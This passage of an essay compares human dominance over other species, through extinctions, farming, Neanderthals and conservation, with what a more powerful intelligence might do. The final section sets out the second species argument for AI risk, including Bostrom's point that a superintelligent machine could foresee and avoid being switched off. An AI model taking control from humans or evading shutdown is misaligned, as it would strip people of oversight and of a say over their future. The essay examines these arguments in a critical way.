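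Another possibility is that earlier human relatives had already killed off the most vulnerable African species. The largest tortoises and the sabre-toothed cats disappeared from Africa first, long before *Homo sapiens* existed. If earlier human relatives were responsible, Africa's losses look light partly because the count leaves out these earlier extinctions. The first explanation would mean that animals can adapt to a dominant species if it becomes dominant slowly enough, but this one gives much less reason to think so.

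### Hunters or climate?

Large animals are vulnerable to hunting because they breed slowly. Suppose a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 4 percent. The population then shrinks by about 1 percent a year, falling by about a quarter after 30 years and to about 66 animals after 500. Rabbits can more than double their numbers in a year, so losing the same 4 percent would hardly affect them. A few hunters could therefore have wiped out a species of large animal without ever killing many at once, and perhaps without noticing.

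People lived alongside the large animals they hunted for a long time. Sites in South America where people killed these animals span about 10,000 years, so Svenning and colleagues reject some researchers' earlier argument that humans exterminated the megafauna of the Americas almost at once.

The main alternative explanation for the extinctions is climate. The last ice age brought large swings in temperature and rainfall, and it ended at about the time many American species disappeared. Some local declines coincide with a change in climate. In southeastern Brazil, large animals became scarcer between 15,000 and 11,000 years ago, as the region got wetter.

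Earlier ice ages had equally violent climate swings without comparable extinctions, which counts against climate as the cause. Relatives of the elephant lived through many changes of climate over 16 million years in North America and 18 million in Europe, then vanished from both. Most of the extinct species also lived in temperate or tropical regions, where the end of the ice age was less disruptive than in the Arctic.

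Mud from lake beds provides more precise evidence. Certain fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, and their spores settle in the mud, so a layer with few spores suggests that few large animals lived nearby. In parts of North America, the spores decline between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before a sharp cold spell that some researchers have blamed for the animals' decline. At one Australian site, the spores declined 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. Growth rings in mastodon tusks show that these elephant relatives were maturing at younger ages in their last thousand years, which is not what happens to animals that are running short of food.

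Researchers can also use the differences between the two copies of an animal's genome to estimate how many of its ancestors were breeding at various times. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* applied this method to 139 large mammal species that survived the extinctions. It found that 91 percent of them declined, even though the loss of competitors might have allowed them to multiply. The declines had become widespread on every landmass by some time between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of modern humans explains that pattern better than climate does.

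Svenning and colleagues conclude that climate played little part. Their evidence is strong, but not all of it comes from independent studies. Svenning also co-wrote *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014), for instance, which compared losses country by country. But *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* found that models combining human arrival with climate best fit the pattern on five landmasses. Archaeologists have also found no kill sites in Australia or New Guinea, where the losses were worst, although few sites of any kind survive from that period. It's hard to believe that most of these species would have died out without humans, but it's still unclear how much climate contributed, especially to the extinction of particular species.

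### Extinction, decline and loss of habitat

A species can lose 99 percent of its population without adding to the count of extinctions. For example, in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total mass of whales and other marine mammals has fallen by about 70 percent since the 1850s, while only about 2 percent of marine mammal species have died out.

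They also estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. Their share of the total has therefore dropped from about half to about 5 percent. Most of that change came from the growth in people and livestock, which added many times more weight than wild mammals lost.

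Biologists dispute how to estimate the total mass of wild mammals. One group of critics used local population densities to estimate that 158 species alone weigh 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that about 85 percent of that mass comes from ten species and that the estimate implies implausibly large populations. The dispute makes little difference to the overall picture, because wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the total even if we added all 55 million tonnes to the 60 million.

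Estimates for the distant past are much less certain. Our World in Data estimates that the mass of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85 percent over the last 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people who repeat estimates of prehistoric animal mass have largely ignored the uncertainty in those estimates.

Habitat loss is distinct from population decline. Livestock production occupies over a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and *Circling the drain* cites an estimate that people have altered 70 percent of the land where plants can grow. But a species can decline while its habitat remains intact, as whales did when people hunted them. Ecologists also describe "empty forests", where the trees still stand but hunters have removed most of the large animals.

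Habitat loss does eventually lead to extinctions, but not in proportion. Ecologists often estimate the number of species in an area with the formula:

number of species = *c* × areaᶻ

Here *c* depends on the kind of place and organism, and *z* is often around 0.25. If people clear half of a forest, the rest can support 0.5 to the power 0.25, or about 84 percent, of the original species. If they clear 90 percent, the rest can still support about 56 percent. The formula is crude. Species that the remaining forest cannot support may take decades or centuries to disappear, so a country can destroy most of a forest while recording hardly any extinctions, and go on losing species long after the clearing stops.

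### Is a sixth mass extinction under way?

By one common definition, a mass extinction eliminates at least 75 percent of species within a geologically short time. Many biologists say humans are now causing a sixth mass extinction, after the five largest in the fossil record.

Wiens and Saban (2025) challenged this in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. They searched the records of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses species' risk of extinction, and found 102 genera of plants and animals that have died out since 1500. More than half were birds or mammals, and 76 percent lived only on islands. The 102 genera make up 0.45 percent of genera with at least one assessed species, or 0.05 percent of all known genera. The first percentage is more informative because the second counts every unassessed genus as a survivor.

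Wiens and Saban were responding to a 2023 study in which the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that genera of land vertebrates were disappearing faster and faster. Whether the losses seem to be speeding up depends partly on the period used to count them. Wiens and Saban found more extinctions in the twentieth century than in any earlier one. But when they counted by decade, the most extinctions came in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the rate has since declined.

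That decline may be smaller than it looks, because biologists are slow to declare a species extinct. The records list another 37 genera as "possibly extinct", and the worst decade for those was the 1960s. Adding them makes some recent decades look considerably worse, though the worst decades overall stay the same. Islands may also be losing fewer species partly because the most vulnerable ones are already extinct.

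Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes a companion study by Saban and Wiens of 912 species that died out over the same five centuries. Introduced animals were the most frequent cause on islands. Most threatened species today live on the mainland, where habitat destruction is the main danger. Saban and Wiens conclude that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones, which is as good a reason not to take comfort from a falling extinction rate as it is not to extrapolate a high one.

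Ceballos told Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that the disagreement is mostly about semantics. Ehrlich said that counting species misses the point if only small populations of most insects survive. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven, 2020) had already based much of its case on the loss of thousands of populations of critically endangered animals. These losses matter, since a plant gains little from a pollinator that is too rare to visit it. But a small population can sometimes recover, unlike an extinct species, so it is better to report the declines as declines than to count them towards a mass extinction.

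Ceballos is right that the dispute is partly about words. *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* finds no definition of "mass extinction" that all scientists accept, and *Forty years later* notes that the five famous mass extinctions differ only in degree from many smaller ones. It also says that the current rate of loss may be the second fastest in half a billion years, although the number of species lost so far is very small. Rates are hard to compare, however, because geologists can often measure a past extinction only as an average over hundreds of thousands of years. A catastrophe that lasted five centuries could therefore look mild in the rocks.

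Estimates of the loss also depend heavily on the starting date. Wiens and Saban start in 1500 and find that fewer than 2 percent of mammal genera have died out. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, Hatfield, Allen and colleagues start about 130,000 years ago, early enough to include the megafauna, and find that 11 percent have. They also cite estimates that about 12 percent of bird species have died out in that time, mostly on islands. They conclude that human-caused extinctions fall far short of those caused by the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs, when about 76 percent of species died out, but probably exceed those in most other events since then, with the possible exception of a poorly understood one about 34 million years ago.

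This seems the fairest description of the losses so far. Forecasts that humans will wipe out 75 percent of species within a few centuries assume that all threatened species will soon die out and that others will then follow at the same rate, which would require new threats to emerge. But Wiens told Science News that climate change could plausibly eliminate 30 or 40 percent of species in the next hundred years.

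### What people want from a species

Human dominance has affected species very differently, depending largely on what people wanted from them. People hunted mammoths and whales for their bodies, and both became much rarer. Forest animals often decline because people want the land they live on, even if nobody wants anything from the animals themselves, as happened to some gorillas.

Other wild species do well because people tolerate them and have changed the landscape in ways that suit them. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports that the white-tailed deer, common across North America, has the greatest total mass of any wild land mammal. Wild boar have benefited from the removal of wolves and other predators. People's tolerance usually has limits, and in many places they shoot deer and boar that become a nuisance.

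Farmed animals have multiplied the most. There are now more than a billion cattle, all descended from the aurochs, a large wild ox whose last known member died in Poland in 1627. The original wild form of at least one of the two domestic camel species is also extinct. Population size alone is a poor measure of how well cattle have fared, because their owners decide where they live and for how long.

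Dogs probably have the best position of any domesticated animal. They vastly outnumber wolves, and many owners spend heavily on their health and grieve when they die. Even so, people decide whether pet dogs may breed and what their puppies will look like. Breeders have given pugs and bulldogs such short faces that many struggle to breathe. A large share of the world's dogs have no such owner and live by scavenging. Affection protects an animal much better than usefulness does, but only if a particular person cares about that animal.

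### Chickens

Chickens are by far the most numerous birds in the world, with well over 20 billion alive at any time. They descend mainly from the red junglefowl, a bird of Asian forests that can live for many years. Chickens raised for meat usually live for five to seven weeks. In most countries, hatcheries for the egg industry kill male chicks within about a day of hatching, because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

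Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that their legs often can't support them. In *Leg disorders in broiler chickens* (2008), Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed about 51,000 birds in Britain at an average age of 40 days. More than a quarter walked poorly, and about 3 percent could hardly walk.

Crowding farm animals can raise a farmer's total profit even when it makes the average animal worse off. Farmers have good reason to keep their animals alive until slaughter, and a sick flock is usually bad for business, but extra birds can make up for a lower profit on each one. Suppose a farmer earns 50 cents per bird from a barn of 10,000 chickens. If he crowds 13,000 into the same barn, more of them fall ill and the profit drops to 45 cents per bird, but his total profit rises from $5,000 to $5,850.

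Natural selection can also make a species numerous without making its members happy, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants. Wild birds suffer from hunger, parasites and predators, and most die young, so their lives are not an ideal standard. Some farm animals are probably better off than some wild ones. But if the typical meat chicken experiences more suffering than pleasure, adding billions more increases the harm and shouldn't count as success.

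### Neanderthals and other human relatives

The species most like humans have not fared well. Neanderthals lived across Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. In *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), Tom Higham and colleagues estimated that they overlapped with modern humans in Europe for between 2,600 and 5,400 years. This was long enough for dozens of generations of contact, though both populations were sparse and may rarely have met.

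Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherit about 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Even with such a small share, modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals instead of replacing them, if there were few enough Neanderthals. For example, if 49,000 modern humans had completely absorbed 1,000 Neanderthals, their descendants would have had about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Natural selection also removed some of that DNA, which makes the original proportions harder to work out.

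Competition with modern humans could have driven the Neanderthals extinct without fighting. In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled two populations that shared the same territory and found that a mortality difference of about 2 percent could eliminate the weaker one in about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Modern humans' advantage might have come from better clothing, wider trading networks or more reliable ways of passing on skills. Archaeologists have found very little direct evidence of violence between the two groups.

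The Neanderthals may also have been at risk of extinction before modern humans arrived. Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000 individuals in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019). The simulations included the harm from inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, and chance variation in births and deaths. Together these could drive even the largest of the populations extinct within 10,000 years. The model shows that Neanderthals could have died out even if modern humans were not superior, but it doesn't rule out that modern humans contributed. Neanderthals had survived for a very long time in small numbers, and it would be a striking coincidence if they happened to die out just as modern humans arrived. Modern humans could also have kept Neanderthal groups apart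 by occupying the best valleys, which would have made all three problems worse.

Modern humans also interbred with the Denisovans, an Asian group known mostly from its DNA, and some people in New Guinea inherited several percent of their genome from them. The small-bodied *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, disappeared about 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans were spreading through the region, but nobody knows whether the two species met. The last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java more than 100,000 years ago and probably died out before modern humans got there.

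A commenter on the forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* claims that humans wiped out every other large-brained, highly social ape that evolved in the human line over the last seven million years. This can't be right if "humans" means *Homo sapiens*, because *Homo habilis* and *Paranthropus*, which the comment mentions, died out hundreds of thousands of years before our species appeared. Earlier members of the human line may have displaced some of their relatives, but for most of those relatives there is hardly any evidence either way.

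### How much of the harm was intentional?

People have sometimes set out to eliminate a species. Tasmania's government paid for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Governments also paid hunters to clear wolves from large parts of Europe and North America. More often, species have disappeared because people killed animals or cleared land without intending to wipe out a species.

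The primatologist Christine Webb nonetheless thinks attitudes are the underlying cause. In Harvard University's *‘Human exceptionalism is at the root of the ecological crisis’*, she argues that a belief in human superiority, rooted in Judeo-Christian religion and Western thought, makes people feel entitled to use other species as they like. But the megafauna extinctions began tens of thousands of years before either tradition existed. Prehistoric artists often depicted the largest animals, which Svenning and colleagues see as a sign of respect. That respect didn't save the mammoths, because people still needed to eat and probably couldn't tell that the whole species was declining.

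Webb's argument works much better for recent times, when people have known the consequences of their actions, than for times when nobody understood them. A company that clears a forest today can look up which endangered animals live there. It may not want to harm them, but it has decided that they matter less than the timber or the farmland. Attitudes can make a real difference to that decision.

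### Conservation

Humans are the only species known to deliberately protect others from extinction. Ancient rulers restricted hunting, sometimes on moral grounds and often to keep the game for themselves. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka forbade killing many kinds of animals. Polish kings guarded the last herd of aurochs in the sixteenth century, but failed to save it.

Conservation on a large scale is much more recent. The United States created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, while hunters elsewhere in the country were killing bison by the million. Most governments agreed to limit trade in endangered species only in the 1970s, and a ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. By then people had killed most of the great whales, and cheaper substitutes had replaced whale oil for most purposes, so people gave up little by stopping.

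Conservation has still achieved a good deal. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021) asked experts to judge what would have happened to the most endangered species without it. They estimated that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993, and that the extinction rate would otherwise have been about three to four times as high. These estimates can't be checked directly, but some cases are hard to dispute. The European bison died out in the wild in the 1920s, and all those alive today descend from a handful of captive animals.

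Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's bison and beavers have each increased by more than 16,000 percent since the early 1960s. The percentages are so large partly because so few animals were left. An increase of that size would turn 50 animals into about 8,000. Most such recoveries have happened in rich countries, while large animals continue to decline across much of the Global South. Marine mammals have recovered somewhat in recent decades, but their total mass is still about 70 percent below its 1850s level. About 47 percent of living mammal species that weigh 10 kilograms or more are threatened with extinction. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) describes conservation as highly effective in targeted cases but far smaller in scale than the losses.

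Legal protection can also weaken once a species recovers. Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800 percent since the 1960s, mostly because people stopped killing them. As wolves returned to farming areas and attacked livestock, farmers and hunters pressed for more freedom to shoot them. In 2025 the European Union lowered the wolf's legal status from "strictly protected" to "protected".

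## What can a species infer from its own dominance?

Four common lessons that people draw from human dominance are that something like humans was bound to emerge, that humans will stay dominant, that intelligence tends towards kindness because humans are capable of it, and that a more powerful intelligence would give humans special treatment because they are exceptional. Each starts from a true or plausible claim about humans, but needs a further assumption to support its conclusion.

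### Interviewing only the winners

The argument that something like humans was bound to arise rests on one example. The only planet we know to have life produced a dominant intelligence, so it seems natural to suppose that planets with life usually do.

*Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) shows where this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose an urn holds many red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws one at random and it is white, you can sensibly guess that most of the balls are white. But suppose instead that you sleep while someone draws ball after ball and wakes you only when a white one comes up. You would wake to a white ball whether nearly all the balls were white or only one in a million, so it tells you almost nothing about the rest.

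Humans cannot tell how likely their rise was just from the fact that it happened, because the question is only asked on planets where a species able to ask it evolved. Similarly, if reporters interview only lottery winners, viewers cannot tell from the interviews how likely a ticket is to win, because they never see the losers. They would see winners every week whether one ticket in ten won or one in ten million, as long as enough people played.

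Our existence does tell us a little. If each of *N* suitable planets has an independent chance *p* of producing life, then:

P(life on at least one planet) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With 10 million planets, life somewhere is practically certain if *p*, the chance of life arising on each planet, is one in ten, and still 99.995 percent likely if *p* is one in a million. The probability falls to 63 percent if *p* is one in 10 million, and to 0.1 percent if *p* is one in 10 billion. Our existence is therefore evidence against extremely low values of *p*, but it doesn't help us choose among the higher ones. A larger number of planets also makes our existence compatible with a lower *p*, which weakens the popular argument that life must be common because there are so many planets.

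Balbi and Lingam calculated how much an estimate of life's chance of starting on a habitable planet depends on the prior. If the galaxy has 10 million habitable planets, someone with an optimistic prior could be 95 percent confident that the chance is at least 5 percent. Someone who gave every order of magnitude equal weight could be as confident only that it is at least about one in 10 million, and a pessimist only that it is at least one in 400 trillion. The same reasoning applies equally to the rise of a dominant species.

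Our dominance doesn't show that a species like us was likely to evolve, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where one did. Evidence about whether humans were a fluke has to come from elsewhere, such as the timing of evolution or the traits that evolved repeatedly. A second planet would be especially useful, because astronomers would be here to study it whether or not it had life.

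### How far the mediocrity principle goes

The mediocrity principle lets us assume that our own case is typical until we have evidence otherwise. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) defends this as a good betting strategy, using the example of a meeting whose organisers put a white or black hat on each guest. Suppose the guests can't see their own hats but know that 80 of the 100 hats are white. If they all bet that their own hat is white, 80 of them will win.

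This works because the guests know the mix of hats. Suppose instead that you can see only your own hat, which is white. You might guess that most of the other guests are wearing white too. If the doormen turned away everyone in a black hat, you would be right about the guests in the room, but you could be badly wrong to assume that most of the hats the organisers handed out were white. Similarly, humans could be typical of dominant intelligences even if hardly any planets produce one.

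Physicists disagree about whether we should assume even that much. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) imagine a theory that predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere who far outnumber humans. Suppose there were 1,000 of them for every human. A person who regarded herself as a random draw from all the intelligent beings in the solar system would then have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of being human, so she would count being human as strong evidence against the theory without ever looking at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki call this the "selection fallacy", because nothing drew us at random from such a group. They add that they are both human, and that it would clearly be wrong to treat this as two independent draws and conclude that the theory is about a million times less likely.

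*Typicality Defended* (2007) agrees that we have no evidence of a random draw, but argues that we should still calculate as though one had occurred. Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, suggests testing typicality as a hypothesis alongside the theory, then using the best combination to infer how typical we are. This seems the most sensible approach, since how typical we are depends so much on what we are compared with. Hartle and Srednicki point out, for example, that humans are not typical of compact objects weighing between 10 and 100 kilograms.

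*Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* goes further and concludes that the principle is too ambiguous to be useful. That is too harsh if we treat the principle only as a starting assumption. But it doesn't imply that humans are average in power, since our earlier comparison with other vertebrates showed that they are extreme outliers. Balbi and Lingam similarly point out that Earth is one of a great many planets but orbits a less common kind of star than most of them do.

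The principle also doesn't imply that humans would suffer an average fate under a more powerful intelligence. It's unclear what the average would be. Mammoths, pet dogs and meat chickens have all lived under human dominance. Farm animals make up most of the weight of non-human mammals, but nearly all mammal species are wild. Anyone who expects "the usual treatment" has to choose one of these groups as the comparison, and the principle provides no basis for choosing.

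### Staying on top

Forecasts that a dominant group will stay dominant are usually right. Over about 135 million years of dinosaur dominance, a prediction made once a century that it would last another century would have been right about 1.35 million times and wrong once. Unlike dinosaurs, humans can also notice a threat and plan a response.

The argument is weak because it assumes that the conditions behind past success will continue. Dinosaurs had an excellent record until the asteroid arrived. *Homo erectus* survived longer than modern humans have so far, but still went extinct. Human dominance is also untested against a rival more capable than people. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes humans as living on an "evolutionary plateau", where no other creature can answer them with arguments or principles.

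People may also overestimate their ability to fix whatever goes wrong. The primatologist Christine Webb argues in *The Arrogant Ape* (2025) that belief in human superiority makes people feel immune to problems they have caused (as reported in a review by Tague, 2025). Her example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by blocking some sunlight. She worries that it could disrupt weather and food production while giving people an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Technology has solved many serious problems before, so it's not necessarily arrogant to hope that it will do so again. But that hope should rest on evidence about the particular technology, not on humans' dominance over other species.

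We can reasonably expect humans to remain dominant for the next century if nothing important changes, but this is a poor reply to someone who has identified a specific change that could end human dominance.

### Is every view of the future strange?

People often dismiss such a change because it would make our own time suspiciously important. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he was sceptical for many years for this reason. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he now argues that nobody can avoid a strange conclusion.

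He himself thinks advanced artificial intelligence may cause productivity to explode this century, after which people or machines could start to settle the galaxy. He estimates that settling all of it would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and probably much less. The settlements might then last for tens of billions of years. If so, settlers from a single planet will have filled the galaxy, and people alive today are among the very first of an enormous number of people.

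A more conservative person might expect the same thing to happen in 500 or even 100,000 years. Karnofsky replies that this makes almost no difference on the scale of the galaxy's history. On a chart 1,500 pixels wide covering 15 billion years, each pixel stands for 10 million years, so a delay of 100,000 years would not show. The conservative view still places us at an extraordinary moment, although he accepts that it makes the matter less urgent for people now.

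The galaxy may never be full of settlements, because space travel is too hard, nobody wants to go, or humans die out first. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 percent. But he finds it strange to be nearly certain that one of them will happen, because that takes great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people in the distant future.

The title therefore claims more than the argument supports. The view that humans will probably never settle the galaxy isn't very strange, since species die out all the time and most ambitious projects fail. Strangeness is also a poor guide to probability. Even if every view were equally strange, some would have much better evidence. We can't infer from the galaxy looking empty whether artificial intelligence will transform the economy by 2100.

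The doomsday argument, which *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) tries to revive, is a more technical objection. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, there is a 95 percent chance that you are not among the first 5 percent. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, the eventual total is probably below 2 trillion, far too few to fill a galaxy. The paper supports this kind of reasoning with the example of a woman with amnesia who has to guess which country she was born in, and who should think a populous country more likely than a small one. But she can look up each country's population, whereas nobody knows how many people will live in the future. Hartle and Srednicki's objection applies here too, because we were not drawn at random from a list of all past and future people.

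Karnofsky's argument gives us little reason to expect any particular future, but it does show that we can't reject a forecast merely because it would make our time unusual. He says he would change his mind if astronomers found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because whatever had kept those beings from spreading would probably stop us too.

### Does intelligence lead to kindness?

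Conservation takes intelligence, since people have to understand that a species is in danger before they can try to save it. Many people have also extended their sympathy over time to foreigners and animals. These facts suggest, but do not prove, that a more intelligent being would be kinder still.

Human kindness may come mostly from our history as social apes rather than from our intelligence. Tague notes that some groups of wild chimpanzees are more empathic than others, although they are presumably about equally intelligent. Among humans, concern for animals doesn't simply increase with understanding either. In *Putting Humans First Is Not Natural*, Webb describes research in which American adults overwhelmingly chose to save one human over several animals, even over 100 dogs or pigs, while children often chose the animals. Researchers have since found the same pattern in several European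 countries.

These dilemmas are an imperfect measure of kindness, because the adults may have cared as much about dogs as the children did, but more about people. Still, the adults knew far more about the world, and that knowledge didn't make them put animals first. Webb thinks they had learned from their society to value animals less.

Williams sees concern for animals as part of a human way of life, and notes that the word "humane" covers compassion for both people and animals. He doubts that our values have any source outside human life. If he is right, a different kind of intelligence need not share them. Some philosophers disagree and think that any rational being could come to accept the correct moral principles. But a being could recognise a principle and still not act on it, as people do when they break promises they know they should keep.

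Even a kind dominant intelligence might harm us. Williams imagines benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They conclude that too much human independence causes instability, so they painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. These aliens would spare our lives and might keep us comfortable, but they would not be benign in the sense used here, because we would lose our say over our future. Williams also argues that a being who felt all the suffering in the world would want to destroy the planet to end it. Many people who want to reduce suffering would reply that they also value happiness, but compassion could still be dangerous in a powerful being that cared only about suffering.

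Human kindness shows that intelligence and kindness can go together. It doesn't show that they usually do.

### A ruler made for humans

The idea that a more powerful intelligence would make an exception for humans depends partly on how exceptional humans are. Webb argues that scientists have exaggerated this. In a talk reported by Harvard University, she compared their approach to measuring with "a ruler made for humans", by which any other animal will fall short.

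Much of Webb's evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers often compare captive chimpanzees in restricted, artificial surroundings with free humans. The American Scholar's *Time for a Demotion*, a favourable review of her book, adds that laboratories often keep primates at 85 percent of their normal weight so that they will work for food. Webb compares this to starving a child before a maths test. The humans in these studies mostly come from rich Western countries, although reasoning and spatial ability vary considerably between cultures.

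The tasks can be unfair too. For decades, researchers tested for self-awareness by checking whether animals recognised themselves in a mirror. Dogs rely more on smell, and Webb reports that they easily pass a scent version of the test. Cuttlefish have passed a version of the marshmallow test, which psychologists designed to see whether small children could wait for a better reward.

In *Human Uniqueness from a Biological Point of View*, Reich (2023) argues that people are biased towards thinking themselves special and that genetics has repeatedly shown humans to be less unusual than they thought. The anthropologist Richard Klein proposed that a single mutation made modern behaviour possible about 50,000 years ago. *FOXP2*, a gene that affects speech, seemed a good candidate because it had changed twice in the human line since the split from chimpanzees. Then researchers found both changes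 in Neanderthals. Some human populations had also largely separated more than 100,000 years ago, so a later mutation would probably not have reached everyone, yet people everywhere have full command of language. Reich says a single crucial change is "running out of places to hide", though he doesn't completely rule one out.

All this is good reason to distrust claims about a vast gap between human and animal minds, but some gap remains. Apes raised and trained by people for years still absorb very little human culture, so a poor upbringing can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for human dominance also doesn't depend on laboratory tests. Reich himself says that humans occupy a niche that no other species exploits.

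Webb also objects to treating dominance as success, and asks what would happen if we measured success by cooperation instead. She says that more than two-thirds of papers in the journal *Ecology* study competition, while fewer than 2 percent study cooperation. But humans would also do well by that measure, since few other animals cooperate with so many strangers. This cooperation is one of the main reasons humans have so much power over other species.

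### Why humans matter to humans

Some of Webb's critics defend human exceptionalism as a moral idea. Wesley Smith chairs the Center on Human Exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute, an American advocacy group. In the institute's *Just Another Animal?* (2026), he describes human exceptionalism as two connected beliefs, that all human lives have equal and unique value and that only humans have moral duties. On this view, trampling a farmer's crops is immoral for a person but not for an elephant. Smith adds that anyone who thinks it worse to run over a child than a squirrel is already a human exceptionalist. He warns that people who come to see themselves as just another animal will act like one.

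His point about duties is strong. Webb wants people to treat other species better, and it would make no sense to ask this of a leopard. The squirrel example shows that most people value a child more, but many of them would still reject Smith's wider view. Someone can prefer to save the child and still think factory farming is a terrible wrong.

Desmond and Ramsey note that political philosophers have also relied on distinctive human capacities. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a just society without knowing their own class or personality, but he assumed they could reason. Critics objected that this leaves out people who can't reason in the required way. Explaining human rights by any capacity risks excluding the humans who lack it.

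Williams avoids the problem by treating species membership itself as the reason to favor human beings. If we learn that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how clever they are. Peter Singer and others call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to defend themselves relied on false claims about other people's abilities, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself. He claims only that humans matter more to us, since he thinks the universe has no point of view from which they could matter more. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends this position against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams underestimates the similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

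Whether or not Williams is right about human ethics, his argument offers no protection from a more powerful intelligence. If humans may favour their own kind out of loyalty, another kind of being could do the same. Smith's argument offers little protection either. A new intelligence might have moral duties to us, but it could ignore them, as humans have often ignored the duties Smith says they have to animals.

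Humans might instead base their claim to special treatment on intelligence. Robert Nozick argued that if we claim a right to eat animals because they are less intelligent, we would have to grant the same right to visitors who were as far above us as we are above the animals. Williams answers that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how far it falls below us. By that standard, a creature that can make plans and follow an argument would deserve protection however intelligent other creatures were. This is the best reason for thinking that humans might count as exceptions, but it works only if the more powerful intelligence adopts the same standard, and it might well use one designed for itself.

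Unlike gorillas, humans can also object to how they are treated and offer something in return for better treatment. That could matter a great deal to a being that was willing to listen or needed something from us. But many colonised peoples argued eloquently against their rulers for generations without much effect, even though both sides were human.

### Typical or atypical

Suppose a tenant has had only one landlord, who repaired the roof but kept most of her deposit. If he was typical, she should expect the next one to do much the same. If he was unusual, she has learned little about the next one, who could be better or worse, so she shouldn't conclude that the next one will be honest.

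If humans are typical of dominant intelligences, what they have done to other species is evidence of what the next one would do. That record includes extinctions and factory farms, as well as national parks. If humans are atypical, we can infer little from their record about a successor, but that is no reason to expect it to be benign.

A dominant species can also be typical in some traits and atypical in others. Humans might be typical in taking land from other species but atypical in regretting it. If so, the reassuring parts of the human record, such as that regret, would be the least likely to recur in a new dominant intelligence.

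To expect better treatment from a successor than it gave other species, a species needs to identify a particular difference between the successor and itself. A tenant whose old landlord kept deposits to pay gambling debts can be more hopeful about a new landlord who doesn't gamble, but only if she knows that gambling caused the problem and that the new landlord has no other pressing need for money. Similarly, a machine doesn't eat, so it would lack the need for food that led humans to hunt large animals. But people have also destroyed animals' habitats for timber, minerals and space, and a machine could have its own uses for the land.

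## How likely is a new dominant intelligence to be benign, judging by past cases?

A machine's need for land would threaten people only if the machine had the power to take it. The second species argument is that machines more capable than humans could gain such power and use it at our expense, leaving us as powerless as we have left other animals. People often use this comparison to warn about artificial intelligence (AI), but it's not clear what probabilities it supports.

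### The second species argument

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the argument into three premises in its 2024 page *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential.

1. Humans dominate other species, and sometimes drive them extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
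2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
3. AI will be that species.

The premise about losing control combines two claims that people can accept separately: that humans would lose control, and that this would be a disaster.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on how humans came to be in charge. He writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so a machine with a better brain could take over our position. In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, he asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals hadn't switched humanity off, since they had good reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be better at this than we are.

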